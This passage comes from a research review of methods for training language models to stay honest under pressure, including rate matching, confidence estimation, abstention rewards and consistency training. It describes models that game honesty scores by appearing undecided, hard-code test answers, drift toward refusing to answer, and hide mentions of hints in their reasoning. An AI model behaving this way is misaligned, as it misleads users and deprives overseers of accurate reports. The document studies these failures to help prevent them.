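Llama 3.2 1B looks more honest than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the main score, at 86.9% against 73.4%, but Claude lied less often when both models committed to an answer. Llama's 49% is close to what random guessing would produce on yes/no items, so some of its apparent lies and honest answers may be noise.

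The added column excludes both evasive replies and cases where the model has no belief. Ren and colleagues' normalised score excludes only the missing beliefs, which is fairer to a model that has a belief but declines to state it. Training compute and honesty are still negatively correlated on this score, but less strongly, so missing beliefs among small models explain only part of the correlation. Ren and colleagues suggest that as models learn more facts, they lie about the additional facts more often than they refuse or answer honestly.

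Normalising creates its own selection problem, because each model's score covers different questions. A small model may be scored mostly on famous facts, and a large one on obscure facts too. Researchers can instead compare two models only on the questions that both pass, as De Marez and colleagues did for models before and after instruction training. This makes the comparison fair, but it covers fewer questions. In their study, the 28,704 paired observations came from only 87 distinct questions, each repeated with several false answers and kinds of pressure.

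### Could a model learn to appear undecided?

If a trainer used MASK's main score as a reward, a model could get a higher reward by having fewer recognisable beliefs. The score is 1 − bl, where b is the share of items on which the model appears to have a belief and l is the share of those on which it lies. With b at 80% and l at 50%, the score is 60%. Halving either b or l raises it to 80%. The model could lower b without giving inconsistent answers, because MASK also records "no belief" when the replies show that the model lacks the knowledge.

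The normalised score, 1 − l, removes the reward for having fewer beliefs in general, but a model could still improve its score by appearing undecided on the questions it would otherwise lie about.

This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result for MASK. It applies only if the model being trained supplies the neutral answers that determine its reward. If a frozen copy of the original model supplies them, as in the recipes described earlier, the model being trained can't change its recorded beliefs. The incentive returns if the trainer remeasures beliefs in later rounds or chooses between finished models by their scores.

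An obvious fix is to score explicit honesty 1, a missing belief 0 and a lie −1. Researchers have studied similar rewards for accuracy, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under these rewards, a rational agent should answer whenever its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is one half when λ is 1. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that a model trained in small steps may not learn this rule. It can drift towards never answering and take an extremely long time to recover.

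*KARL* (2026) explains how a model can learn to stop answering when training compares several responses to the same question. Early on, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining is the better response in each of these groups, so training keeps reinforcing it, and the model may stop answering before it has found the correct answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study in which a model trained on two deduction tasks learned to always answer "Unknown" on one of them. These results make the concern about honesty rewards plausible, since a model can learn to say it doesn't know just as easily when the question is neutral.

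### Why a trainer might still drop them

The best reason to drop unsettled items is that their labels may reflect random variation instead of honesty. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They first labelled a reply as sycophantic if the answer changed after a hint. But hints sometimes changed answers at random, towards or away from the user's view, and all these changes were counted as sycophancy. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with access to the correct answers, it changed about 25% of them, and 46% in tests of whether a model judges a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own.

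Some of those corrections didn't concern noise, because the reviewer often decided that sycophancy wasn't lying. Still, Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model with low confidence may change its answer because of how the question was framed, rather than to mislead anyone. A detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise agreement with the user instead of lies.

Errors in individual labels matter more for training a model than for ranking models, and MASK may contain many such errors. Smith and colleagues found that MASK's labels often differed from those of a language model that read the whole conversation.

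Changing an uncertain answer can also be reasonable. A user's opinion is weak evidence, but on a question like U it may be enough to justify a different answer. Guo and colleagues use the term "pure sycophancy" only for changes on questions where the model's samples had all agreed, and suggest reducing the other changes by improving the model's knowledge. Training a model to keep an arbitrary answer to U could make it stubborn without making it more honest.

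If the only possible target is a flat "yes" or "no", it therefore makes sense to drop questions like U. Dropping questions like L loses more, because a trainer can find the model's usual answer by taking enough samples. The trainer can keep both kinds of dropped questions for testing. If the trained model resists pressure on them too, the filter did little harm. If it resists only on the kinds of questions it was trained on, the filter left a gap that wouldn't show up in a test set filtered the same way.

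### What to report

A study should at least report the share of questions it dropped, by topic and by model, along with its agreement rule and the number of samples. An overall figure of 30% could mean that every subject lost a similar share of its questions, or that one subject lost nearly all of them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), for example, gives the number of questions that passed its checks for each model and each kind of pressure, and omits the results for Gemma-2-9B under pushback because only 12 examples remained.

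Ren and colleagues combine missing beliefs with evasions and refusals in their main chart. Researchers reporting honesty scores should list missing beliefs separately and measure their share again after training, using the same neutral questions as before. If the lie rate falls while that share rises, the model may have learned to appear undecided.

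## What can replace a single answer as the target?

A trainer who doesn't want to record "yes" or "no" for an unstable question has three options besides dropping the question. The trainer can use the whole answer distribution as the target, train the model to state its uncertainty, or pay for outside labels on the questions where the model's own labels do the most harm. The table shows what each approach would record for L, U and W.

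| Target | L | U | W | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 70% "yes" | 55% "yes" | 90% or 20% "yes" from one wording, 55% from both | Many sampled answers per question during training |
| Stated confidence | "Yes", 70% sure | "Yes", 55% sure | "Yes", 90% sure, or "no", 80% sure, from one wording; "yes", 55% sure, from both | About 20 sampled answers per question before training |
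| Answer or abstain | "Yes" | "I don't know" | "Yes" or "no" from one wording, "I don't know" from both | The same samples, and a risk that the model abstains too often |
| Outside label | The correct answer | The correct answer | The correct answer | Someone who can find the answer |

The third row uses a cut-off of 60% confidence, which follows from a reward scheme described below.

### Matching how often the model gives an answer

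*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* describes a way to train on rates instead of single answers. The trainer picks a behaviour that a program can mark as present or absent, such as choosing the option a user suggested. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The model answers the neutral prompt and the pressured prompt many times each.
2. The program sets T to 1 for each response that shows the behaviour and to 0 for the others, then works out the rate for each prompt.
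3. Each response to the pressured prompt earns the reward −(p_x − p_ref)(T − p_x), where p_x is the rate under pressure and p_ref is the neutral rate.

Suppose a model chooses the user's wrong option 40% of the time under pressure and 5% of the time on the neutral prompt. A response with the wrong option receives a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response receives −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Both rewards approach zero as the rate under pressure falls toward 5%. If the rate fell below 5%, the signs would reverse and the model would receive a higher reward for choosing the wrong option.

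For a yes/no honesty question, the behaviour can be answering "yes". If pressure lowers the share of "yes" on L from 70% to 20%, each "yes" gets a reward of +0.40 and each "no" gets −0.10, until the share is back at 70%. Unlike a reward for matching a recorded answer, this reward doesn't push the model towards 100% or give it a fixed sampled answer to memorise.

The target still contains some measurement error. With 128 samples, the measured share on L or U has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The reinforcement learning method rescales rewards to a standard spread before each update, so a small chance difference between two rates can still have a sizeable effect on the model. These effects go in random directions and should mostly cancel out.

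### How well rate matching works

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B on 64 multiple-choice questions, with 128 samples for each of the two prompts. The pressure was a short argument for a wrong option, which the prompt attributed to someone else. For comparison, they trained the same models with Chua and colleagues' three-step recipe on 2,048 questions and 2,048 ordinary instructions. They tested both methods on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with the kind of pressure used in training and five new kinds.

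The three-step recipe reduced switches to the suggested wrong option more than rate matching did on the kind of pressure used in training. On new kinds of pressure, the two methods did equally well for Llama. For GPT OSS, rate matching reduced switching on average but the recipe didn't, mainly because the recipe made the model worse at resisting a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

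Rate matching also had the advantage of mostly preserving a model's mentions, in its reasoning, of a hint that changed its answer, although these mentions became less common for GPT OSS on the trained kind of pressure. The recipe made models less likely to mention such hints, which makes the influence harder for a human or another program to detect. The recipe trains the model to reproduce a whole response written without the hint, whereas rate matching rewards only the final choice.

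The test is noisy. The untrained models answered only 11–13% of the exam questions correctly without hints, so many of their answers were probably guesses. The researchers compared one neutral answer with one pressured answer per question, and they acknowledge that sampling caused some of the switches they counted.

Rate matching needs few questions but a lot of computation. In the team's tuning experiments, the recipe needed at least 2,000 questions for a clear effect, while rate matching needed 64. But those 64 questions required 16,384 sampled responses, each up to 20,480 tokens long.

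Gupta and colleagues later compared rate matching with three other methods on the same 1,213 questions, using models that answered with a letter and no reasoning. For rate matching and the three-step recipe, the table shows how often a wrong hint changed an answer that was correct without the hint.

| Model and training | Trained kind of hint | Five new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, untrained | 49.0% | 54.6% |
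| Gemma-2-2B, three-step recipe | 11.6% | 42.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, rate matching | 9.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-step recipe | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rate matching | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Rate matching looks best throughout, although it also made models ignore correct hints. The Llama result is convincing, but part of the Gemma result comes from a side effect. Rate matching left Gemma answering D 54% of the time, and a model that favours D will seldom follow a hint towards A, B or C. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by giving the untrained model similar letter preferences. After the correction, rate matching reduced the effect of new hints on Gemma by 18.9 points and the recipe reduced it by 16.4, so most of the difference between them disappeared. On Llama, the corrected reductions were 19.4 points for rate matching and 0.3 for the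 recipe.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with its own prompts and settings. At the middle learning rate, rate matching cut switching from 65% to 36% under the kind of pressure used in training. The original team's records show a fall to about 14%, so the effect was in the same direction but only a little over half as large. Chance may explain some of the gap, since the training had only 16 steps. Gupta and colleagues also tested a merged version of the weights, which may have contributed because merging had weakened rate matching in their other experiments.

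### Keeping the neutral answers in place

The reward allowed Gemma to drift towards D because the reward compares the model in training with itself. A model that always answers D gives each letter at the same rate with and without the hint, which leaves no difference for training to correct. In Gupta and colleagues' trials, Gemma collapsed in this way at five of seven learning rates, giving the same kind of output on at least 95% of validation questions.

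The original paper describes a remedy, an anchor reward for responses to the neutral prompt. It has the same form as the main reward, with the untrained model's rate as the target, so it penalises the model for changing its neutral answers. The original team left it out of their experiments because they had picked the suggested option at random from the wrong ones and saw little risk that its neutral rate would drift. When Gupta and colleagues added the anchor, Gemma's most common letter made up only 30% of its answers, although training still collapsed at the two highest of the four learning rates they tried.

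An honesty trainer should use the anchor, because the target is what the original model believed. On questions with several options, the trainer should also match the rate of every option. The paper shows that this can be done by adding up one reward per option, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions. The anchor is still needed, because a model that always answers D would also match the rate of every option.

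The choice of neutral wordings matters most for W. With one reference wording, as in the experiments, rate matching would train the model to say "yes" 90% of the time under the first wording and 20% under the second. The method can instead average the rates from several wordings, which would make the target for W 55% under either wording. Averaging removes the effect of the wording on the pressured answers but leaves them as unsettled as the answers to U. Each additional wording requires another 128 samples per question.

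The paper also describes a version with no neutral prompt, which moves the rates for all prompts towards their average. This is useful when every prompt carries the unwanted influence, but it works badly for honesty training. If L gets 70% "yes" on the neutral prompt and 20% under pressure, the target for both is 45%, so the pressure has changed the majority answer in the target from "yes" to "no".

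### Matching the probabilities of a frozen copy

The on-policy method of Han and colleagues also keeps the answer distribution, but it reads probabilities directly instead of estimating rates. The penalty for a token y in the model's answer to the pressured prompt is

log P_student(y | pressured prompt) − log P_teacher(y | neutral prompt),

where the student is the model in training, the teacher is the frozen copy, and both probabilities also depend on the tokens written so far. If pressure has lowered "yes" on L from 70% to 20%, and the answer is a single word, a "no" gets a penalty of log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. A "yes" gets log(0.2/0.7), or −1.25, which amounts to a reward. The average penalty is lowest when the two distributions match, so L would return to 70% and U to 55%.

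Because the copy is frozen, the target can't drift as it did for Gemma. But the copy is given only one wording at a time, so the targets for W would again be 90% and 20%. If the trainer alternated between the two wordings, the model would settle at 60% "yes" instead of 55%, because this penalty averages the log-odds of the two targets instead of their probabilities.

Han and colleagues found less sycophancy with this method than with supervised fine-tuning, but their comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the distribution. For the supervised version, they took one answer per question at temperature 0 and reused it for every pressured prompt built on that question, giving 14,222 training pairs from 4,998 questions. These greedy answers leave out the model's uncertainty. The source of the training text also differed, since the on-policy model learned from its own current responses,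 and either difference could explain the result.

The on-policy method damaged other abilities less. After sycophancy training, GPT OSS 20B lost 15 to 35 points on three general tests with the supervised method and at most about 7 points with the on-policy one. But the on-policy method was slower and more expensive. Three on-policy runs took about 48 hours and cost about $50 in computing, while six supervised runs took about 2.5 hours and cost about $9, including generating their data.

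Unlike rate matching, this method compares whole responses, including the reasoning. A frozen copy that isn't given the user's hint will assign a low probability to any sentence about it. Training could therefore make the model less likely to mention hints, as the three-step recipe does.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A model trained to match its answer distribution still tells one user "yes" and another "no" on U, and neither user learns that the model was almost as likely to give the other answer. A statement such as "probably yes, but I'm only 55% sure" would be more useful and can stay the same across conversations.

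*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains models to estimate their confidence before they answer. It uses "honesty" in a different sense from MASK, to mean that a model's confidence matches its chance of being correct. The method has two stages:

1. The model answers each question once with greedy decoding and 20 times at temperature 1. The share of the 20 answers with the same meaning as the greedy answer becomes the confidence target. This stage needs no answer key, and the researchers used about 568,000 questions.
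2. The trainer takes a small set of questions with known answers and replaces the target with the share of sampled answers that are correct.

Both stages train the model to minimise the squared error between its prediction and the target. The best prediction is then the average target for similar questions, so sampling errors partly cancel. On L, a share measured from 20 samples has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is tolerable when the model learns from thousands of questions.

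The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers got a higher confidence score than its wrong ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the confidence score | Question sets used in training | Other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 73.6% | 70.2% |
| First stage only | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| 1,000 correctness labels, no first stage | 73.4% | 77.3% |
| Both stages, 1,000 correctness labels | 84.4% | 84.5% |
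| Both stages, all correctness labels | 86.5% | 85.8% |

The first stage alone did nearly as well as drawing 20 samples for every new question, so a model can learn to predict how often its answers agree without repeated sampling. Adding 1,000 correctness labels then worked almost as well as adding more than 560,000.

The first stage is the relevant one for honesty in MASK's sense. Suppose a model always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The first stage gives its answer a target of 100%, which fits what it appears to believe, and the second gives it 0%. The second stage can usefully teach a model which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, but it no longer measures what the model believes. The difference was largest on one set of questions that require combining facts, where agreement scored 55.4%, barely better than guessing, and the two stages with 1,000 labels scored 82.1%.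 The model evidently gave many wrong answers as consistently as correct ones.

Using the method for honesty would require two changes. First, the confidence score is a number that comes from a small component added to the model and never appears in the reply, so a trainer would have to teach the model to state the measured share in words. Second, the trainer would have to teach the model to give the same statement on neutral and pressured prompts. Training only on the pressured prompts would create a new inconsistency, since the model would say a flat "yes" when asked neutrally and hedge under pressure.

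All 20 samples also answer the same wording. For W, this would teach the model to be 90% sure of "yes" under one wording and 80% sure of "no" under the other, which is arguably worse than an unexplained "yes" or "no". Spreading the samples across wordings would give 55% "yes" for both. Even then, the share of answers may differ from the model's real confidence.

### What models learn from "I don't know" labels

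A simpler way to express uncertainty is to abstain. A trainer can give every settled question its usual answer and every unsettled question the label "I don't know". The model also learns from the labels on unsettled questions how to answer new questions that it can't settle.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They called a question unfamiliar if the model did poorly on it before fine-tuning. The model can't easily learn a separate answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can reduce its training loss by learning which labels such questions usually have. Kang and colleagues predicted the model would then make the same blind guess on new unfamiliar questions.

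In one experiment, the labels on familiar multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those on unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's answers approached an even split between B and C. When the labels on unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly over A to D, the model's answers approached an even spread over all four.

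This result gives trainers another reason to avoid shared errors in honesty labels. If most unsettled questions in the training set are labeled "no", the model may learn to answer "no" to new unsettled questions. Kang and colleagues used an old model and deliberately arranged the labels, so a mild imbalance might affect a newer model less.

They then used the same effect to teach abstention. When they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead put the same number of these labels on randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

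Noisy measurements can therefore make abstention labels wrong too. If a trainer writes "I don't know" whenever three neutral answers disagree, some questions like S get that label by mistake and about a quarter of questions like U don't get it. The trainer should also measure familiarity by how well the model's answers agree with each other. Kang and colleagues scored it against the correct answers, which here would put "I don't know" on false beliefs that the model holds steadily.

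A model can learn from rewards when to abstain, without a fixed agreement rule. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and either −3 or 0 for abstaining. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model learned to guess when abstaining scored −3 and to abstain when it scored 0.

Under the second scheme, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being correct is above 60%, because 2p − 3(1 − p) is then positive. To train for honesty, the trainer could score each answer against a fresh neutral answer from the original model instead of the correct answer. Saying "yes" would then earn an average of 1.75 points on S, 0.5 on L and −0.25 on U, so the best policy is to answer S and L and abstain on U. Abstaining is also best on W if the neutral answers come from both wordings, because "yes" again averages −0.25. If they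 come only from the first wording, "yes" averages 1.5 points and the model would learn to sound sure.

These figures describe the best policy, and training may not find it. In the 2026 studies of abstention rewards described earlier, some models drifted towards never answering. A trainer should therefore check how often the model abstains on questions like S, where it has no reason to.

### Buying labels for the most misleading questions

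The third alternative is to get some labels from outside the model. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which labels are worth getting from outside when a model trains on its own majority answers to mathematics problems. Their scores measure whether answers are correct. When the model trained on majority votes alone, its accuracy rose and then collapsed. The labels had started to become less accurate before the collapse. Training stayed stable when the team removed the wrong labels.

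The value of a correct label depends on how much it would change the training signal. For each problem, the training method gives every sampled response an advantage, meaning its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The team calculated one list of advantages from the correct answer and another from the majority answer. The distance between the two lists shows how badly the majority vote would mislead the model. Calculating it requires the correct answer, so the team trained two small classifiers to predict it from the sampled responses and the model's activations. At each step:

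1. The first classifier estimates how likely each majority answer is to be correct, and the method keeps the most reliable ones as labels.
2. The second classifier predicts how misleading each of the remaining labels would be.
3. The trainer buys correct answers for the most misleading labels, up to 20% of all problems, and drops the rest.

The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3. In the rows for random and most divided votes, problems without a bought label kept their majority answers as targets.

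| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% bought at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% bought where votes were most divided | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% bought with the two classifiers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Buying a fifth of the labels at random achieved almost nothing, as did buying labels where the votes were most divided. In both cases, the model still trained on many wrong majority answers. Both strategies improved when Wang and colleagues discarded every problem without a bought label, so much of the classifiers' advantage comes from identifying which problems to discard. In the best setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, the method kept the majority answer on 25% of problems, bought labels for 20% and dropped the other 55%.

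The second classifier would add little on yes/no questions. If the sampled answers are mixed and the majority is wrong, every response gets the exact opposite of its correct advantage, whether the vote was 55 to 45 or 90 to 10. The distance is then always at its maximum, so the trainer only needs to estimate which majorities are wrong.

In honesty training, an expert who supplies a label knows the correct answer but not what the model believes. If the model believes something else, training it to give the correct answer only under pressure would teach it to contradict its belief. Correct answers are safer on questions like U, where the model has no firm view, provided the trainer also teaches them on neutral prompts. This improves the model's knowledge, so the trainer should measure its neutral answers again before using them as honesty targets.

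When measuring beliefs, the equivalent of buying labels is to take more samples on the questions where they help most, with more repeats for questions like L and a second wording for questions like W.

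## Can training turn an arbitrary answer into a fixed belief?

Before training, the model answers "yes" to question U 55% of the time. If it answers "yes" 99% of the time after training, without having learned anything about the subject, training has entrenched the answer, which means it has made an unsettled answer stable and confident without new evidence. Entrenchment is hard to detect after training because an entrenched answer passes the repeat checks that MASK uses to decide whether a model has a belief.

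Training can entrench an arbitrary answer in one round if the model memorises its label, or over several rounds even if each one changes the model only a little.

### How a small lead grows

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe how training on a model's own majority answers can become a feedback loop:

1. The model answers a question many times (64 in their main experiments), and the most common answer becomes the label.
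2. Training rewards the answers that match the label, so the model gives that answer more often.
3. The updated model votes again, and the same answer wins by more.

With 64 samples of U, "no" would win the first vote about one time in five. If the update that follows is large enough to make "no" the more likely answer, later votes will favour it too.

Majority-vote training usually improved accuracy in Liao and colleagues' experiments. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy from 7.7% to 15.8% on a hard contest. But on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, it lowered another small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When the team checked the proposed solutions with a logic solver and gave the verified ones more votes, accuracy rose to 78.5%. On three mathematics tests, similar checks changed the winning answer on 5.4%, 10.8% and 12.9%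 of questions.

The paper illustrates the growing vote share with one example, but Wang and colleagues measured it over a whole training run in the contest experiment described earlier. The votes became nearly unanimous while the labels stayed wrong, and the model's accuracy eventually fell to zero. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most proposed remedies treat a wrong majority as a fixed fault, although it can get worse during training.

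Someone training a model to match its own beliefs can break the loop by taking every label from a frozen copy of the original model, as the three-step recipe of Chua and colleagues does. A solver or a reference book can't supply these labels, because neither shows what the model believes. The loop returns if the trainer measures the model's beliefs again after each round and trains on the new answers, or rewards the model for agreeing with its own current majority answer.

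### Ten rounds of five draws

A simple calculation shows how fast repeated rounds of training could fix the model's answer to a question. Suppose that in each round the trainer draws five new answers from the current model, and training makes the model answer "yes" as often as it did in those five. If three of the five are "yes", the model will then answer "yes" 60% of the time.

Let p be the share of "yes" before a round. The chance that two answers differ is 2p(1 − p). After a round with n draws, its average value is

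2p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n),

so with five draws it falls by a fifth each time. For U, it falls from 0.495 to 0.495 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.05, after ten rounds. By then, about 87% of training runs would have reached a point where the model always gives the same answer.

The answer a run settles on is random. The average share of "yes" across runs stays at 55%, so 55% of runs eventually settle on "yes" and 45% on "no". On L, 30% of runs would settle on "no", although the original model said "yes" 70% of the time.

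Majority votes fix an answer faster and favour the one that is already ahead. The last column of the table shows what happens when the trainer collects many labels for U in each round, each the majority of five answers, and the model learns to match their average.

| Round | Five draws: average chance that two answers differ | Majority labels: share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 39.6% | 59% |
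| 2 | 31.7% | 67% |
| 3 | 25.3% | 80% |
| 4 | 20.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 5.3% | Almost 100% |

Larger samples slow the random version. With 64 draws per round, the chance that two answers to U differ is still about 42% after ten rounds. Drawing from the frozen original model prevents the effect from building up. With five draws per round from that model, the average chance that two answers differ would stay at 39.6% after any number of rounds, because each round starts again from 55%.

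### Does a question's own label matter that much?

The calculation assumes that each question's answer follows its own label. Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements contradict this for large batches. In two Qwen3 models, a question's own gradient accounted for only 0.09–0.38% of the change in its answer. In the smaller model, a step along a question's own gradient changed its output less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient.

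With so little influence, five lucky draws shouldn't settle U in a single update. But Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when training repeats questions. Their runs lasted 20 steps, with 256 questions per step. Wang and colleagues used batches of 24 from a set of only 30 questions and went through the set 240 times. A question's small effect can add up if it has the same direction each time while the effects of other questions vary. The ten-round calculation is therefore a better guide to training with many passes over a small question set than to one pass over thousands.

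Training on the other examples in the batch could also entrench the model's usual answer on U, whatever U's own label. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers far more than the accuracy of majorities, so the model mostly learned to give the answer it already usually gave more reliably. If this effect carries over to unsettled facts, the share of "yes" answers on U will rise from 55% towards 100%, even in runs where U's label happened to be "no".

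Learning from other questions can also correct wrong answers. Among new problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, the majority became correct about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. These were mathematics problems, which share methods. The benefit would probably be much smaller for unsettled facts such as treaty dates, which have little to do with one another.

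### Consistency fits arbitrary answers too

Even a perfect consistency score wouldn't show that training had picked out what the model believes. Researchers have analyzed this problem for probes of a model's activations.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed finding a model's knowledge without any labels. The method reads the activations for a question followed by "Yes" and for the same question followed by "No". A probe turns these into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that the completed statement is true. Training then minimises

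(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes the probe for giving both statements a probability of about 50%. The idea was that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss with any assignment of "yes" and "no" to the questions. For example, the rule could be "yes" for every question with an even number of letters and "no" for the rest. A probe that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the rule gives "yes", and reverses them when it gives "no", has a loss of zero. For 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such assignments. The proof doesn't establish which of them training will produce.

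The loss is also higher for an uncertain answer than for an arbitrary but certain one. A probe that gives U a 55% chance of "yes" and a 45% chance of "no" is perfectly coherent, but its loss is 0.45², or about 0.20, while a probe that is certain of either answer has a loss of zero.

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Without the extra words, the probes could usually tell positive reviews from negative ones. With them, accuracy fell to chance, and many probes instead separated the reviews by which word had been added. When the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes again learned the most prominent feature, which was Alice's opinion.

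Those probes left the language model unchanged, whereas consistency training changes its answers. But some training objectives also favor a settled answer. If a trainer gives a reward of 1 whenever two sampled answers agree, U earns 0.505 on average, and a model that always says "yes" or always says "no" earns 1. Objectives that match the whole answer distribution, such as rate matching, don't favor a settled answer.

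The model's existing leaning is probably the most prominent feature in consistency training, so the model should settle on its more common answer more often than on the other one. For U, that leaning is slight. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tests ways of repairing inconsistent answers and reports no effective method for making answers both consistent and in agreement with reality.

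### What consistency training strengthens

The largest study of unwanted side effects is by Africa and Mani. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied consistency training and measured whether the misbehaviour became more or less common:

- Reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to a programming test.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects.
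- Spurious correlations, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy, tested by asking the model to confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

Five of the seven methods compared produce new training labels from the model's output by choosing its most confident answer, ranking answers from different sampling procedures, keeping answers that agree across formats, asking the model to revise a draft, or having it grade its own answer. The other two are the three-step recipe and the method that matches internal activations.

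Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their counts for the four behaviours add up to 682. The 602 figure appears to leave out half of the 160 runs that used the last two methods. The table shows the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell and, in brackets, the average change in percentage points. The figures for the five labelling methods come from subtracting the results for the other two methods from the totals.

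| Behaviour | All seven methods | Five labelling methods | Three-step recipe | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 53% | 95% (−48.5) | 100% (−55.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 64% | 95% (−17.5) | 95% (−17.2) |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | 50% | 70% (−13.2) | 30% (+9.5) |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 26% | 35% (+10.0) | 10% (+18.8) |

Consistency training mostly suppressed reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but mostly amplified sycophancy. The labelling methods reduced reward hacking in only slightly more than half of their runs, so the overall figure depends heavily on the last two methods. The sycophancy result is weaker for the three-step recipe than for activation matching. With 20 runs, 35% isn't clearly different from an even split.

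The models' starting behavior explains part of the sycophancy result. Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy with the same two methods, but they started with models that behaved well on neutral prompts. Africa and Mani started with models they had trained to be sycophantic, so the models' own answers to neutral prompts were often sycophantic too. Across the Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models and barely changed it in instruction-tuned ones.

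Africa and Mani also tested why the effects differ. They prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers amplifies misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and suppresses it if they are less likely to be. In practice, the score was only weakly related to misbehaviour, and misbehaviour rates usually differed by less than 10 points between low- and high-scoring answers. Training on a single unselected answer suppressed reward hacking about as well as training on the highest-scoring of up to 16.

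In a control experiment, the team trained models on one greedy answer per prompt, with no scoring or selection, and reward hacking fell by 7.1 points. Training on self-generated text therefore accounts for some of the suppression of reward hacking. Sycophancy changed by −0.7 points in the control, compared with +4.2 for choosing the most confident answer and +7.8 for revising a draft. Selection and revision may therefore strengthen sycophancy, although the paper gives a significant paired difference only for the method that compares formats.

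Their broader explanation is that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is consistent across prompts and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacks took many forms. One measure of this is that labels from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is indirect evidence, because two models can give different labels even if each is perfectly consistent.

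The explanation doesn't give a clear prediction for U. When training suppresses an unstable reward hack, the model can go back to doing the task properly. But when training suppresses an unstable "yes", the only other answer is an equally unstable "no". Training that removes the variation therefore has to leave one of the two in place, unless the model can also say that it is unsure.

### Correct hints lose influence too

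An entrenched answer would do less damage if the model still changed it for good reasons. Gupta and colleagues tested whether consistency training teaches a model to tell correct hints from wrong ones. They compared four training methods on 1,213 questions, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B", which were correct on 239 of the questions.

The clearest comparison used questions that the model got wrong without a hint, and added a hint to either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint on more than half of the questions. After training, they followed both far less often. The drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints, depending on the model and method.

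All four methods reward a model for ignoring the hint, so some loss was to be expected. The three-step recipe used the model's own unhinted answer as the target even when the hint was correct. That answer disagreed with the hint on 144 of the 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama. Changing the targets to account for whether the hint was correct mostly made the training less effective overall.

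Ignoring these hints may be reasonable, because they contained no argument or source and only about 20% of them were correct in training, slightly below chance for a question with four options. The result doesn't show that the model would also ignore a reliable document, although Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting useful persuasion.

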